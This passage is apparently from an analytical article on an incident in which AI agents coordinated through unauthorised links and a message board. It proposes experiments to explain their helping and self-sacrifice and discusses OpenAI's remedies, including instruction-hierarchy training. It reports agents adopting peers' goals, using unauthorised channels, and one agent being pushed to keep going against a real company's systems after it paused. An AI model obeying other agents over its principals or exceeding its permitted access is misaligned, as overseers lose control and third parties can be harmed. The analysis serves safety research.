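The agents' stated reasons can't show which explanation is correct, and the category that covers the 21 agents includes both helping peers and reciprocity. Researchers could test the explanations by giving agents a permitted message board and harmless tasks, then changing one condition at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

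| Change | Expects reciprocity | Pursues its own task | Helps out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that no one will return favours | Stops helping | No change | No change |
| Messages become anonymous | Helps less | No change | No change |
| The agent can solve its task alone | Helps only if it expects to need help later | Leaves the board | No change |

As in the earlier tests for strategic choice, the experimenter should announce each change before it takes effect.

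Such a test would ideally use the internal research model, but OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The training data would be especially useful for testing the third explanation.

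### Helping at a cost

Self-sacrifice is hard to explain by either reciprocity or self-interest. An agent whose run ends can't receive a favour or benefit from what its experiment reveals. To see what else it would need, suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task and gives it up. The information it provides raises the probability of passing by d for each of n other agents. If the agent values another agent's success at w times its own, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

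w × n × d > p

With n = 300 and d = 0.01, the sacrifice gives the other agents three more expected passes in total. To gain from it, an agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to value another agent's success at more than 17% of its own. For an agent with a 2% chance, 0.7% is enough. An agent that places no value on others' success (w = 0) never gains from the sacrifice, whatever its chances.

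The recruiters mostly approached agents with little budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already failed. Even the volunteer with the very large budget thought its chances of passing were close to zero. The sacrifices therefore show that the volunteers gave the group some weight, or obeyed it, but not that they gave it much weight. An agent that volunteered despite having a good chance of passing would be much stronger evidence of concern for others.

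Obedience may explain some cases better than concern for others. One agent told itself, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. The agent that promised to take part and then hesitated also cited fairness and its earlier commitment, which are reasons to keep a promise even if nobody will return the favor.

### Training agents to distrust unapproved instructions

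OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was that agents adopted other agents' goals. In one case, an agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's response includes stricter isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning, and faster alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend. A natural aim of this training is to make models distrust instructions that arrive outside approved channels. OpenAI had worked on a related problem before the incident. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* describes IH-Challenge, a dataset that teaches models to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by those from the developer, the user, and tools. An agent that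 reads a message board through a tool should therefore give the lowest priority to instructions from another agent there.

An internal model trained on this dataset became better at ranking instructions and at resisting malicious ones hidden in tool output. It improved most on conflicts between developers and users. These results may not carry over to a message board, because hidden instructions are usually meant to divert an agent from its task, whereas the peers in July offered help with a task the agent already had. A search found no results published since the incident on whether such training stops agents from following peers on unauthorised links.

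Too much distrust would also cause problems, because an agent in a permitted team has to accept work from its partners. The training would have to teach it to tell approved channels from unapproved ones, rather than to ignore all other agents.

An agent that ignores every order from its peers may still use an unauthorised link to get information. If self-interest explains most of the activity in July, removing agents' reason for seeking these links would help more than getting them to ignore orders. OpenAI names difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as a cause. If an agent could honestly report that its task was impossible and not be penalised for it, it would have less to gain from asking unfamiliar agents for help.
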